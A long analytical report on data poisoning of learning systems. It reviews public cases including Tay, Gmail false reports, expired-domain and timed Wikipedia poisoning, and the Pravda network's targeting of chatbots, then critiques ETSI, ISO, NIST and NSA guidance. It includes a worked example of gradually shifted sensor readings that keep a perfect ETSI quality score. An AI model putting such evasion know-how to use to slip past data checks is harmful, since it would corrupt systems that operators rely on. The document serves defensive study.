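The usual story is that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist. Microsoft's first statement, which Ingram (2016) quotes, supported this version: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." MITRE similarly says that users exploited the "repeat after me" command to fill Tay's training data with abuse, and that Tay then began to abuse innocent users unprompted.

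The "repeat after me" command alone explains many of the tweets, because Tay posted whatever a user typed after it. Users of the message board 4chan had goaded Tay for nearly six hours with little effect before someone found the command late in the afternoon. Instructions appeared on the board five minutes later. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a security blog post, concludes that the abuse had nothing to do with learning. It cites an analysis by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science. Thomas at first assumed that the repeated text also entered Tay's store of language, but withdrew this claim after finding no evidence that Tay had used the text again.

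The blog's conclusion goes too far, because Tay posted some offensive tweets without being given the command. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Such replies could have come from text that Microsoft collected before the launch, or from other users' messages. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Microsoft had designed Tay to work users' text into its replies and tweets. He thought "learning" was a poor word for cutting up and reassembling strings of words. If his description is correct, abusive messages could still change what Tay later wrote to other people, which has the same effect as poisoning.

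Two days after Tay's launch, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not explain how the attack worked. Tay's posts are well documented because they were public, but without that explanation there is only weak evidence of how much of their content came from learning.

A less famous chatbot may be a clearer example. Its developer wrote on the forum Hacker News, after Tay's failure, that the bot had turned racist within a day or two of going live. The developer traced this to one abusive user in the logs but left the bot running. After several months of other conversations, it was much less racist but still had occasional lapses. The comment is pseudonymous and nobody can check the logs, but the slow recovery is what one would expect if honest data gradually diluted the poison.

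### False reports to Gmail

Gmail's users can mark a message as spam, or mark one in the spam folder as "not spam". These reports serve as labels for training the spam filter. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups attack these labels by regularly reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

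Bursztein describes these attacks as attempts and doesn't say that any of them shifted the filter or let spam through, although some later accounts say they succeeded. The post also doesn't explain how Google recognised the false reports or how many accounts sent them. It is still the best evidence that criminals try to poison a commercial system while it learns, because Bursztein worked on the defence. Bursztein adds that this kind of attack is the most common form of poisoning the team observed.

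Gmail was a difficult target because Google combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so an attacker who skewed one classifier still had to get past the rest. Bursztein also recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute to training data. If honest users send a million reports, two each, and a spammer sends 1,000 reports from each of 1,000 accounts, half of all the reports are false. If the system counts at most five reports per account, the false share falls to 0.5%, and the spammer would need 200,000 accounts to bring it back to half. Criminals routinely trade accounts, as Bursztein notes, but the limit makes the attack far more expensive. Hammond mentions a related fix for Tay, which was to stop it from learning from a single user.

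Bursztein also counts ratings abuse as poisoning. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its position in the Google and Apple app stores. False ratings can lower an app's average score without any model learning from them, so this case fits the definition of poisoning less well than the attacks on Gmail.

### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

VirusTotal lets anyone upload a suspicious file and see how dozens of antivirus products classify it. Antivirus companies also collect new samples from the service, so an outsider can put files into their pipelines.

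According to MITRE, which dates the case to 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had arrived within a short time. They contained equivalent text, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compile time, the recorded time at which source code became a program. The researchers found that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one piece of ransomware into many variants. Most of the variants no longer ran, but several antivirus companies still classified them as ransomware.

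The evidence doesn't establish MITRE's conclusion that the variants poisoned the data that models use to recognise this family. A detector that already recognised the original could have flagged a near-copy without any retraining, and MITRE doesn't describe a detector whose behaviour changed afterwards. A model trained on the broken files might have started to flag harmless programs or become worse at recognising the real ransomware, but MITRE documents neither effect. Nobody has identified the uploader or established a motive. Someone only trying out metame could have produced the same files without intending to change a model, in which case the incident would not count as poisoning.

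Other databases repeat the case without adding evidence. keithmanville (2020, *added VirusTotal case-study*) entered it in an early version of the catalogue on 3 December 2020 and credited Christiaan Beek of McAfee with the report. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023) credits the same McAfee team and classes its record as an ATLAS case study. MITRE lists no references for the case, so all three databases depend on one report that readers cannot consult.

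### A traffic jam made of phones

Live data can also mislead a system without poisoning it. In early 2020 the artist Simon Weckert posted a video of someone pulling a cart of 99 smartphones through Berlin while Google Maps turned the streets from green to red. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) explains that each phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation. Their signals resembled those of 99 drivers in slow traffic.

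The trick worked only while the cart was moving along an empty street. If the cart stopped or a car drove past at normal speed, the map showed normal traffic again. One accurate reading could apparently outweigh 99 false ones, perhaps because a car that moves freely is good evidence that the road is clear. Google didn't dispute the demonstration, and one of its Maps engineers wrote that such a stunt was possible.

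The phones changed the map that drivers saw at that moment. They would have poisoned a model only if Google had later trained one on their readings, for example to predict how busy a street usually is, and neither Weckert nor Google reported that it did. A Google spokesperson told CarAdvice that the company continuously refreshes its traffic data from several sources, which suggests that the false jam disappeared soon after the cart left. A poisoned model could have kept making the mistake on later days.

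### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an outsider could get chosen material into the huge collections of web data that developers use to train models. It measured the opportunity for poisoning rather than an actual attack. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and then studied the consequences.

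Many image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each developer who uses a list downloads the images from those addresses. If the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the listed addresses. Every later download will contain the new pictures with the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the developer who uses it see different content.

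"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" measured the share of images in ten datasets that an attacker could control by buying the expired domains they link to. The study looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. It counted a domain as available only if all four lookups failed and a registrar offered it for sale, and it excluded names that speculators already owned. For $60, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the share was between 0.02% and 0.79%, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired.

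Some earlier poisoning attacks needed only 0.01% of the data, but the one Carlini and colleagues use for this comparison also changed the captions, which the new owner of a domain can't do. The attacker could instead look for expired domains whose images already have useful captions, but would then have fewer to choose from. The percentages therefore show how much data someone could have replaced, and a successful attack on a particular model might cost more.

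Many developers train AI systems on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and the program that makes the snapshots visits articles in a documented order. An attacker can therefore predict to the minute when it will reach an article, and insert a false edit just before. Volunteers reverse vandalism within a few minutes on average, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to enter a training set, but one timed this way can be copied before they correct it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned about 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles with such edits. An attacker who knows when a factory's intrusion detector retrains has the same advantage.

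The researchers notified the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six have since adopted the recommended integrity checks, which compare each downloaded image with a published hash, and the most popular download program was patched to support them. The checks reject replaced images, but they also reject genuine images that a website has resized or recompressed, so a developer who applies them strictly loses some harmless data. They also can't detect an image that was already malicious when the maintainer listed it.

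Hashes don't solve the Wikipedia problem either, because the false text is part of the official snapshot. Carlini and colleagues suggested visiting the articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until trusted moderators have had time to correct them, and they notified Wikipedia. They checked for existing exploitation of expired domains and found no sign of it, and knew of no real poisoning attack on a web dataset of this size. A live pipeline that fetches data from outside suppliers could have the same weakness as the image lists if a supplier closed and someone else bought its domain.

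### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites and social media accounts that spread pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, so researchers suspect that the operators write mainly for search engines and AI systems. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models reproduce Russian disinformation. It also cites follow-up research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which found that popular chatbots refer to the network's sites.

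Such a reference is mainly evidence about search. A chatbot that looks up web pages can repeat a false article published the same morning without any change to its parameters, and the company can stop this by blocking the site. A model that had absorbed the claim in training could repeat it with search switched off, and blocking the site would not stop it. To show an effect on training, researchers would have to switch off search and compare models trained on the network's articles with otherwise similar models that were not. Outsiders can rarely do this for commercial chatbots because they can't control the training data.

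The best-known audits did not separate the two effects. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. Seven of them cited its articles, which suggests that they found them through search. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found that four chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5% of answers and referred to Kremlin-linked websites in 8%, usually with a warning. They attribute these answers to obscure topics on which a search finds few reliable pages. The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference, since NewsGuard tested claims that the network was known to promote and included leading questions.

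Neither audit shows that the Pravda network has changed a model's parameters. The 250-document backdoor doesn't establish this either, because it needed a trigger phrase, whereas the network is meant to change ordinary answers about subjects such as the war in Ukraine. The training data on those subjects also contain a great deal of material that contradicts the network's claims.

Opponents of AI companies have announced similar plans more openly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to fill the web with misleading text. It also describes artists who alter their pictures with a tool called Nightshade before posting them, so that models trained on the pictures learn the wrong things. The article doesn't identify any commercial model that the movement has damaged, and it notes that AI companies filter their data before training.

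### What practitioners report

Surveys can reach organisations that don't publish their incidents. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would harm them most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, the most common answer. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. A financial technology company cited the attack on Tay as an example of what it feared, so publicity about a doubtful case may have influenced some of the answers. The interviews measured concern and preparation, but not how often attacks happen.

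*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 139 practitioners about attacks they had encountered and attacks that worried them. Organisations that had faced threats, or expected to become a target, had put more defences in place. But the researchers found no characteristic that predicted which organisations would face threats. Practitioners who already knew about machine-learning security also judged the dangers differently from those who didn't. Such surveys therefore partly measure how well people can recognise an attack.

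Grosse and three colleagues followed this in 2024 with *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which surveyed 271 practitioners and compared the assumptions behind six well-studied types of attack, including poisoning and backdoors, with the way companies use AI. Every type could apply to some real system, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that would seldom be available in practice. The white-box attacks on bank fraud detectors also depend on such information.

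IO, a company that sells compliance software, ran a much larger survey for its *State of Information Security Report* (2025). It asked more than 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States about the previous year, and 26 percent said their organisation had suffered an AI data poisoning attack. If they were right, poisoning affected nearly 800 of the organisations surveyed in one year, while MITRE has recorded two incidents in total.

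Underreporting could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. The figure is better evidence of managers' belief that poisoning is common than of its actual frequency. Respondents may use "poisoning" for prompt injection, spam in a feedback form or ordinary bad data, and a manager who answers yes doesn't have to say which model changed or how anyone knew. An organisation would need good records of its training data to be sure its model had been poisoned, and most of the organisations Kumar and colleagues interviewed said they weren't equipped to secure their systems.

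### Rare attacks or hidden ones

No public case establishes that someone deliberately poisoned a model through a plant's sensors, a bank's transactions or a company's operating records. One explanation is that criminals have easier options. MITRE's catalogue includes two profitable frauds against AI systems that needed no poisoning. In Shanghai, two people animated photographs of other people's faces to fool the tax office's face recognition, then issued false invoices and collected $77 million. In California, a man wearing wigs used forged driving licences to pass an automated identity check. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims and received at least $3.4 million. Both schemes were evasion, which can bring in money as soon as it works, whereas someone who poisons a model has to get false data accepted, wait for the next training run, and hope the effect lasts.

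*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation with a broader collection of 32 security incidents involving AI, some from earlier reports and some newly collected. Many resulted from a failure to follow ordinary security practice. An intruder who can already change a bank's database or a plant's control signals can often steal money or cause damage without involving a model.

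The other explanation is that poisoning happens but remains hidden. Tay failed in public, and Weckert published his own video. The attacks on Gmail became known because someone who worked on the defence wrote about them. The VirusTotal samples attracted attention because they arrived together and had the same compile time, mistakes that a careful attacker could avoid. In a bank, successful poisoning would look like missed fraud or concept drift, and a bank that discovered the cause would have little reason to announce it. If, for example, victims noticed one attack in ten and publicised one in twenty of those, there would be one public case for every 200 attacks on average.

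Access to training data can also go unnoticed. In 2020 an outside researcher registered an account on a badly configured server belonging to the face-recognition company Clearview AI and found keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples. MITRE points out that an attacker with this access could have corrupted later versions of the product, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

These explanations are compatible, and the strength of each depends on the system. Judging by Bursztein's account, poisoning attempts seem to be common where anyone can send feedback with almost no effort or expense. For banks and factories, the lack of public cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because few victims would notice or report one. It is not evidence that hidden attacks are common, since there would also be no public cases if there were no attacks. The two frauds in MITRE's catalogue make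 it somewhat more plausible that criminals who want money quickly rarely use poisoning. They are weaker evidence about a government preparing sabotage, which could wait longer and would gain more from a detector that keeps missing attacks.

Criminals can also contaminate a fraud detector's training data without meaning to. When a bank misses a fraud and nobody disputes it, the transaction stays in the data as legitimate, and the next model learns from that error. Every bank misses some fraud, so this kind of contamination must be far more common than publicly recorded deliberate attacks.

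A bank could measure how much missed frauds had distorted its fraud detector without knowing anyone's intentions. When investigators discover old frauds that the system had labelled as genuine, engineers could correct those labels, retrain the model and compare it with the original on the same payments. If the two models made nearly identical decisions, the missed frauds had done little harm to the detector. If the original approved many more payments resembling the missed frauds, the bank would know that criminals were shifting its detector, deliberately or not. Few outsiders would learn the result unless incident-reporting rules required the bank to disclose it.

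## What published standards and official guidance ask for

Four types of official document deal with AI security. A requirements standard sets out what an organisation must do to claim it follows the standard. A guidance standard offers agreed advice but sets no requirements. A technical report collects information, sometimes in preparation for a later standard. Government advice comes from public agencies, which may have no power to enforce it.

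### What makes a document binding

A document's verbs usually show how binding it is. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, writes "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) uses both. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (TR 104 180, 2026) is a technical report, and its list of permitted verbs leaves out "shall".

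Even "shall" binds only organisations that have undertaken to follow the standard. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) reports that national standards bodies voted to approve ETSI's EN 304 223. Those bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards, a duty that does not extend to companies. Estonia's catalogue entry for the standard lists no directive or regulation connected with it.

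A standard becomes binding when a law, a regulator or a contract requires organisations to follow it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows certain standards still in preparation will be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, though following them is voluntary. Under provision 5.1.2-7 of EN 304 223, a company that works with an outside provider shall investigate the provider and should make sure that it follows the standard. A cautious customer could require this in the contract, which would make the standard binding on the provider.

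Government advice can be influential even when it is not legally binding. Vassilev and colleagues state that NIST's guidance is voluntary, has no force of law and creates no legal defence.

### The European baseline standard

EN 304 223 began as a technical specification in April 2025 and became a European Standard that December. It groups its provisions under 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. Most apply to developers, who create or adapt a model, and to system operators, who run it. Some also apply to data custodians, who control permissions and the integrity of the data. One company can have all three roles.

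Provision 5.2.1-4.1 is the most important for live data. It requires developers, operators and custodians to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data when they design a model, and again when they revise it "in response to user feedback or continuous learning". But it doesn't specify a method, a limit on bad data or a way to test whether the checks work. ETSI also doesn't define "continuous learning", so a company could argue that the term doesn't cover scheduled retraining, although this reading would exclude much of the data that the provision seems meant to cover.

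Several ETSI provisions that mention poisoning are only recommendations. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse threats to their systems, but only recommends that they include data poisoning. Provision 5.4.2-2 recommends that operators check their logs for unexpected behaviour, and lists data drift and data poisoning as example causes. Provision 5.4.2-4 recommends monitoring a model for "sudden or gradual changes in behaviour". Monitoring for gradual changes is useful because attacks such as Boiling Frog rely on small steps, but ETSI doesn't explain how an operator could tell an attack from ordinary drift.

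Two requirements deal with poisoning directly, and both are narrow. Provision 5.2.2-2 applies to developers who let outside customers use a model through a programming interface. It requires controls against attacks, such as limits on how often a customer can send requests, so that nobody can "rapidly poison a model". An attacker who sends a few bad records a week would stay below almost any such limit.

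Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers who use training data from public sources to document where they got the data, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. ETSI's reason is that poisoned data will probably be discovered after training, "if at all". Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording at least the source and the time of collection, so that a developer who hears about a poisoned website can check whether its pages are in the training set. Payments and sensor readings aren't public data, so they fall under a weaker provision, 5.2.4-1.1, which recommends documenting the sources of training data, including feedback from operation.

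The most demanding provision, 5.1.2-2, requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks. No known defence could fully satisfy this. Provision 5.1.3-1.3 makes the task more realistic by letting operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls. ETSI adds in 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls in place.

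ETSI's testing rules leave a gap for models that change a little at a time. Under provision 5.2.5-1, developers shall test every model they release as part of a security assessment. Under 5.4.1-2, they should treat a "major" update as a new version and test its security again, but ETSI doesn't define "major". Retraining a model once may change it very little, but after a year of weekly retraining it may behave quite differently.

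ETSI's definition of poisoning is also narrower than the usual one. It covers malicious data introduced into a training set, but doesn't mention removing data. For instance, a trojan that hides a fraudulent transfer from a customer adds nothing to the training set. A company that followed the definition literally could leave such attacks out of its threat analysis.

ETSI's companion document, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives implementation examples. It is a technical report, so it adds no requirements.

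### The international standard and ETSI's earlier reports

ISO/IEC 27090 is a guidance standard for organisations of every size that develop or use AI systems. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). Its stated aim is to help these organisations understand the consequences of threats specific to AI, and to describe how to detect and mitigate those threats throughout a system's life.

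The full text of ISO/IEC 27090 is for sale, and DIN, the German standards body, offered the final draft from €233.60. The free material consists of the official scope, an abstract and outside descriptions such as *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) by IsecT, an information-security company. IsecT counts at least a dozen threats in the document, including data and model poisoning. Each gets about a page on its nature, its consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps attacks to the stages of an AI system's life, and another covers federated learning.

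Another chapter covers how mitigations interact with threats and with one another. This could help operators of live systems, because a filter strict enough to stop poison can also prevent a model from adapting to real drift. There is no mention of online learning or retraining in the free material, so it is unclear whether the page on poisoning covers data that arrive after deployment.

IsecT criticises the standard for focusing on deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. This matters for live data because, in many factories, a worn sensor or a technician with access to stored records may be a more likely source of bad data than a skilled intruder.

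ETSI has also published two technical reports on parts of the problem. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (TR 104 222, 2024) surveys defences. The clause on poisoning, in its chapter on attacks during training, includes defences that enhance the model itself. An engineer could use the report to choose a method for the "checks and sanitisation" that EN 304 223 requires, but doing so is optional.

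The other report, TR 104 048, summarises how developers obtain training data, reviews existing work on data-sharing protocols, and analyses the gaps to identify possible requirements for future standards on data integrity. An earlier ETSI report with the same title, *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), covered the same subject. The supply-chain approach suits datasets that pass between organisations, where each recipient can check what the previous one sent. It helps less with a factory's own sensors, because an attacker may falsify a reading before the chain begins.

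### Advice from NIST and the security agencies

Vassilev and colleagues set no limits for acceptable risk, because they consider these specific to each organisation and use. Their main contribution for operators is to explain what each defence can and cannot do. They say that ordinary measures such as accuracy usually reveal an availability attack, but only after the damaged model exists, so it is better to prevent the attack during training. One early method tests each record individually and excludes any that makes the model less accurate. They describe targeted attacks as "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and suggest access controls, data sanitization and provenance records to reduce the risk.

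They also describe poison forensics, which traces a deployed model's wrong decision back to the training records responsible. This could help an operator decide which records to remove before retraining, if the operator has kept them.

Vassilev and colleagues argue that in the Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal cases, attackers all acted after the system's release and relied on it continuing to learn from new data. Despite the doubts about those cases, systems that keep learning do give attackers this opportunity.

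The May 2025 advice from NSA and its partner agencies is more practical. The agencies recommend checking a model each time new data or user feedback enters it, holding those data to the same security standards as the original training data, and sanitizing the data before every training run or other process that changes the model's parameters. The last recommendation is clearer than ETSI's wording because it plainly includes scheduled retraining.

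The agencies also advise operators to keep stored data in a cryptographically signed database that allows additions but no silent changes. Anyone who revises a record should sign the revision and store it as a new entry. Before each training run, the operator should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. This procedure would stop an intruder from secretly editing stored readings, but it wouldn't catch readings that were already false when they were recorded.

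The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned examples, as long as there are few of them. This advice is less convincing because, although it should work for a running average, extra clean data barely helped in the language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues.

### Slow drift and sudden attacks

The agencies' advice on drift is the hardest to reconcile with the research. NSA and its partners say that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. They reason that attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and significantly.

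The first half may well be true as a statement about probability. Suppose a plant records 100 slow changes in a year, 99 from wear and the weather and one from a saboteur. Treating every slow change as drift would be right 99 times but would miss the only attack. Gradual poisoning, which Rubinstein and colleagues described in 2008, exploits this kind of reasoning.

The second half of the rule has exceptions too. One of the agencies' examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change every value at once.

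The greater danger is that operators will retrain the system on poisoned data. The agencies recommend correcting drift by retraining regularly on the latest data, but if the slow change is really an attack, this does what the attacker needs. It would be safer to use the speed of a change to decide how urgently to investigate, and to require outside evidence, such as a check with a second instrument, before labeling a large cumulative change as drift.

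### Eighteen ways to score data

None of the documents so far sets a numerical threshold that data must meet. ETSI's TR 104 180, published in May 2026, comes closest. It defines 18 measures of data quality, most with a formula: completeness, reliability, redundancy, accuracy, timeliness, consistency, integrity, uniqueness, precision, availability, coverage, lineage, anonymity, label quality, traceability, confidentiality, measurement bias and representation bias.

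Diego Lopez, chair of the responsible ETSI committee, said the metrics provide a common language and quantitative evidence of whether a dataset suits its purpose (Markovic, 2026, *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*). The group behind the metrics, which included several universities, also built an open-source tool that scores any dataset.

ETSI tried ten of the metrics on a NASA dataset of simulated jet engines wearing out. The dataset has 20,631 rows, each with readings from 21 sensors. The table shows six of the results.

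| Metric | What ETSI measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of one sensor's readings within three standard deviations of their average | 100% |
| Reliability | Standard deviation of a speed sensor, divided by its average | 0.051% (lower is better) |
| Timeliness | Share of simulated transmissions that arrived within 100 milliseconds | 99.4% |
| Traceability | Share of four documentation requirements met | 75% |
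| Measurement bias | One engine's average temperature minus an assumed average for all engines | +2.5 |
| Integrity | Average of the scores for completeness, accuracy and consistency | 100% |

Some of ETSI's scores rest on little evidence. The accuracy test covered 192 readings from one sensor on one engine, or about 0.04% of the sensor values in the dataset, but ETSI used the result in the integrity score for the whole dataset.

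The second trial used 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, which researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Completeness was 99.1% and uniqueness 99.93%. The data did badly on privacy, because age, race, sex and country together could identify some individuals. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women were high earners, a ratio of 0.36. ETSI treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of bias.

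The census data also scored 100% for label quality. ETSI checked whether everyone with capital gains above $50,000 had the high-income label, and all 153 such people did. The check covered only these people, who make up less than 0.5% of the records, so an attacker could have flipped any of the other labels without changing the score.

### Poisoned readings with a perfect score

The accuracy metric for sensor data shows how poison can pass a quality check. If nobody knows the true values, ETSI suggests counting the readings that fall within acceptable limits:

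accuracy = (readings within the limits ÷ all readings) × 100%

The sensor in the trial averaged 642.45, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The limits were set three standard deviations either side of the average, at 640.95 and 643.95.

ETSI prints the first 12 readings of this sensor, which range from 641.71 to 642.56. If an attacker added 1.3 to each, they would range from 643.01 to 643.86. All 12 would still be within the limits and the accuracy score would still be 100%, although the average would have risen by 2.6 of ETSI's standard deviations.

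Most of the other metrics don't reveal the change either. No reading is missing, and every reading still has two decimal places, so completeness and precision stay at 100%. Reliability improves slightly, because the spread of the readings is the same but their average is higher, so the ratio of spread to average falls from 0.0398% to 0.0397%.

A larger change exposes a second weakness. ETSI calculated its limits from the same readings it then tested, so an attacker who shifts all the readings also shifts the limits.

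| Change to the 12 readings | Score with limits recalculated from the changed readings | Score with limits fixed at 640.95 and 643.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Add 1.3 to each | 100% | 100% |
| Add 5 to each | 100% | 0% |

With limits of this kind, the accuracy score cannot fall below 88.9%, however bad the data, because at most one ninth of any set of numbers can lie more than three standard deviations from their average. This follows from Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in statistics.

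Crudely sabotaged data can even score 100%. If an attacker replaced 20 of the engine's 192 readings with zeros, the average would fall to about 576 and the standard deviation would rise to about 196. The limits would then run from about −13 to 1,164, so every zero would pass.

Fixed limits prevent these absurd results. ETSI also gives an expected range of 640 to 645 for this sensor, based on knowledge of the engine, and a reading of zero is far outside it. But the attacker who adds 1.3 stays inside this range too. (ETSI gives the range in degrees Celsius in one place and degrees Rankine in another. On the Rankine scale, 642 is only about 84°C, so a dataset can score 100% for accuracy while its users disagree about what the numbers mean.)

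Measurement bias is the metric most likely to reveal the shift. It subtracts the expected value from each reading and averages the differences, so it would show +1.3. The expected value has to come from a source the attacker hasn't influenced, such as a separately calibrated thermometer. In its trial, ETSI used an assumed average for all engines as the expected value, and it didn't say how much bias would be too much.

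ETSI defines integrity as including freedom from unauthorised changes, and introduces the engine test by asking whether the data violate physical laws or correlations. However, its integrity metric checks only for missing values, values outside acceptable ranges, duplicates and the order of the records. Also testing how the sensors relate to one another would make poisoning harder.

ETSI designed the metrics to assess quality and doesn't discuss poisoning, so it would be unfair to call them a failed defence. They can find many ordinary faults. For example, ETSI points out that a reliability figure of exactly zero may mean a sensor is stuck. But buyers or managers may treat a high score as evidence that nobody has tampered with the data. Attackers could also run their false readings through the open-source tool and adjust them until they score well.

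ETSI recommends turning the definitions into a formal specification with standard test procedures. The calculations need this precision. In one worked example, ETSI gives the standard deviation of five temperatures as 0.75°C. The correct figure is 0.63°C or 0.71°C, depending on which of two common formulas applies, and the report doesn't specify which it uses.

### A factory that retrains every week

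Suppose a factory uses a model to spot overheating machinery and retrains it every Sunday on the week's sensor readings. The factory built the model itself, so it is the developer, operator and data custodian. It has promised a customer to follow EN 304 223. The table sets out its position, where "NSA" means the joint advice of May 2025.

| Task | What the factory must do | What is only advice | What the documents leave open |
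|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse threats | Analyse threats and manage risks (5.1.3-1) | Include poisoning in the analysis (5.1.3-1) | How much the attacker knows and controls |
| Check new data | Repeat checks and sanitisation (5.2.1-4.1) | Sanitize before every training run (NSA) | Which checks to use, and how much bad data is too much |
| Protect records | Control access, track versions and keep an audit trail (5.2.1-4, 5.2.1-2, 5.1.2-3) | Sign the data and every revision (NSA) | How to show that a signed reading was true |
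| Release the new model | Test its security (5.2.5-1) and tell users before the update (5.2.3-4) | Repeat the full evaluation after a major update (5.4.1-2) | Whether a weekly update is major, and what result should block it |
| Monitor | Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | Look for drift, poisoning and gradual change (5.4.2-2, 5.4.2-4) | How to tell drift from poisoning |
| Recover | Prepare, test and maintain a recovery plan (5.2.2-5) | Make sure a known good state can be restored (5.2.1-3.1) | How many old models to keep, and how far to go back |

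The table is based on the assumption that weekly retraining counts as continuous learning, so the factory has to repeat its checks on new data. Requirement 5.2.3-4 is awkward for a weekly schedule because the factory has to notify its users before every model update. That means 52 notices a year, and users may soon stop reading them.

Suppose someone controls the temperature sensor on a bearing and adds 0.2 degrees to its readings in the first week, 0.4 in the second, and so on. Each week, the factory checks for missing values and impossible temperatures, stores the data securely, tests the new model and notifies its users. The factory could meet every requirement in the table and still train the model on false readings.

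After 20 weeks, the model has learned to treat temperatures four degrees above the true ones as normal. The attacker can then stop falsifying the readings and damage the bearing, and the model may overlook the first four degrees of real overheating. The factory's engineers might have noticed the rise if they had followed ETSI's recommendation to look for gradual changes. But under the agencies' rule about slow changes, they would probably have attributed it to drift and retrained the model as usual.

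### General controls or measurable limits

A standard can leave out numbers for good reasons. EN 304 223 covers chatbots and industrial detectors, and no single limit on bad data would suit both. ETSI reached a similar conclusion about its quality metrics, which depend on knowledge of the equipment and on the purpose of the data. The agencies also consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods for filtering the largest models' training data, because the research is changing quickly.

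General controls may also prevent more harm than a limit on drift. Grosse and colleagues found that many security incidents involving AI resulted from failures to follow ordinary security practice. A factory that has never restricted access to its training data should probably do that before it calculates a permissible rate of drift. A published limit would also show attackers how much drift they could cause and encourage companies to do no more than meet it.

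The argument for measurable limits is that a requirement to check data can mean almost anything without them. In the water-plant experiments by Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, poisoning usually worked at the detector's default threshold and became harder at stricter ones. A plant with a loose threshold and a plant with a strict one could both claim to check their data, and an auditor working only from EN 304 223 would have no grounds for preferring either.

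Live data make this problem worse because small tolerances add up. A team that trains a model once decides only once whether to accept its data, but the factory decides 52 times a year.

A standard could deal with this by requiring each operator to set its own limits in advance, give reasons for them, record every breach, and measure the total change from a fixed reference as well as the change since the last update. ETSI's TR 104 180 already handles timeliness in a similar way, providing a formula and letting the organisation choose the deadline. In its example, a bank requires 99% of its transactions to reach the fraud-monitoring system within two minutes.

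The factory could apply this to its bearing by setting a limit of one degree on the total change in the sensor's average since a technician last checked the sensor with a separate thermometer. An attacker who added 0.2 degrees a week would reach the limit in the fifth week and exceed it in the sixth. The factory would then keep the sensor's readings out of the training data until a technician had measured the bearing again.

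A fixed reference also weakens the objection that published limits help attackers, because an attacker who knows the limit can shift the average by at most one degree between inspections.

Such limits could cause false alarms, because a hot summer or ordinary wear could also move the average by a degree. Each false alarm would mean another inspection, so with hundreds of sensors, the factory might have to reserve the strictest limits for those whose failure would be dangerous. A one-degree limit would also offer no protection against a saboteur who needs to hide only half a degree.

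## Standards still being drafted

Standards bodies are writing several documents that could make the general duties more specific. The drafts most relevant to live data come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, which calls its standards Recommendations.

### How a work item becomes an ITU standard

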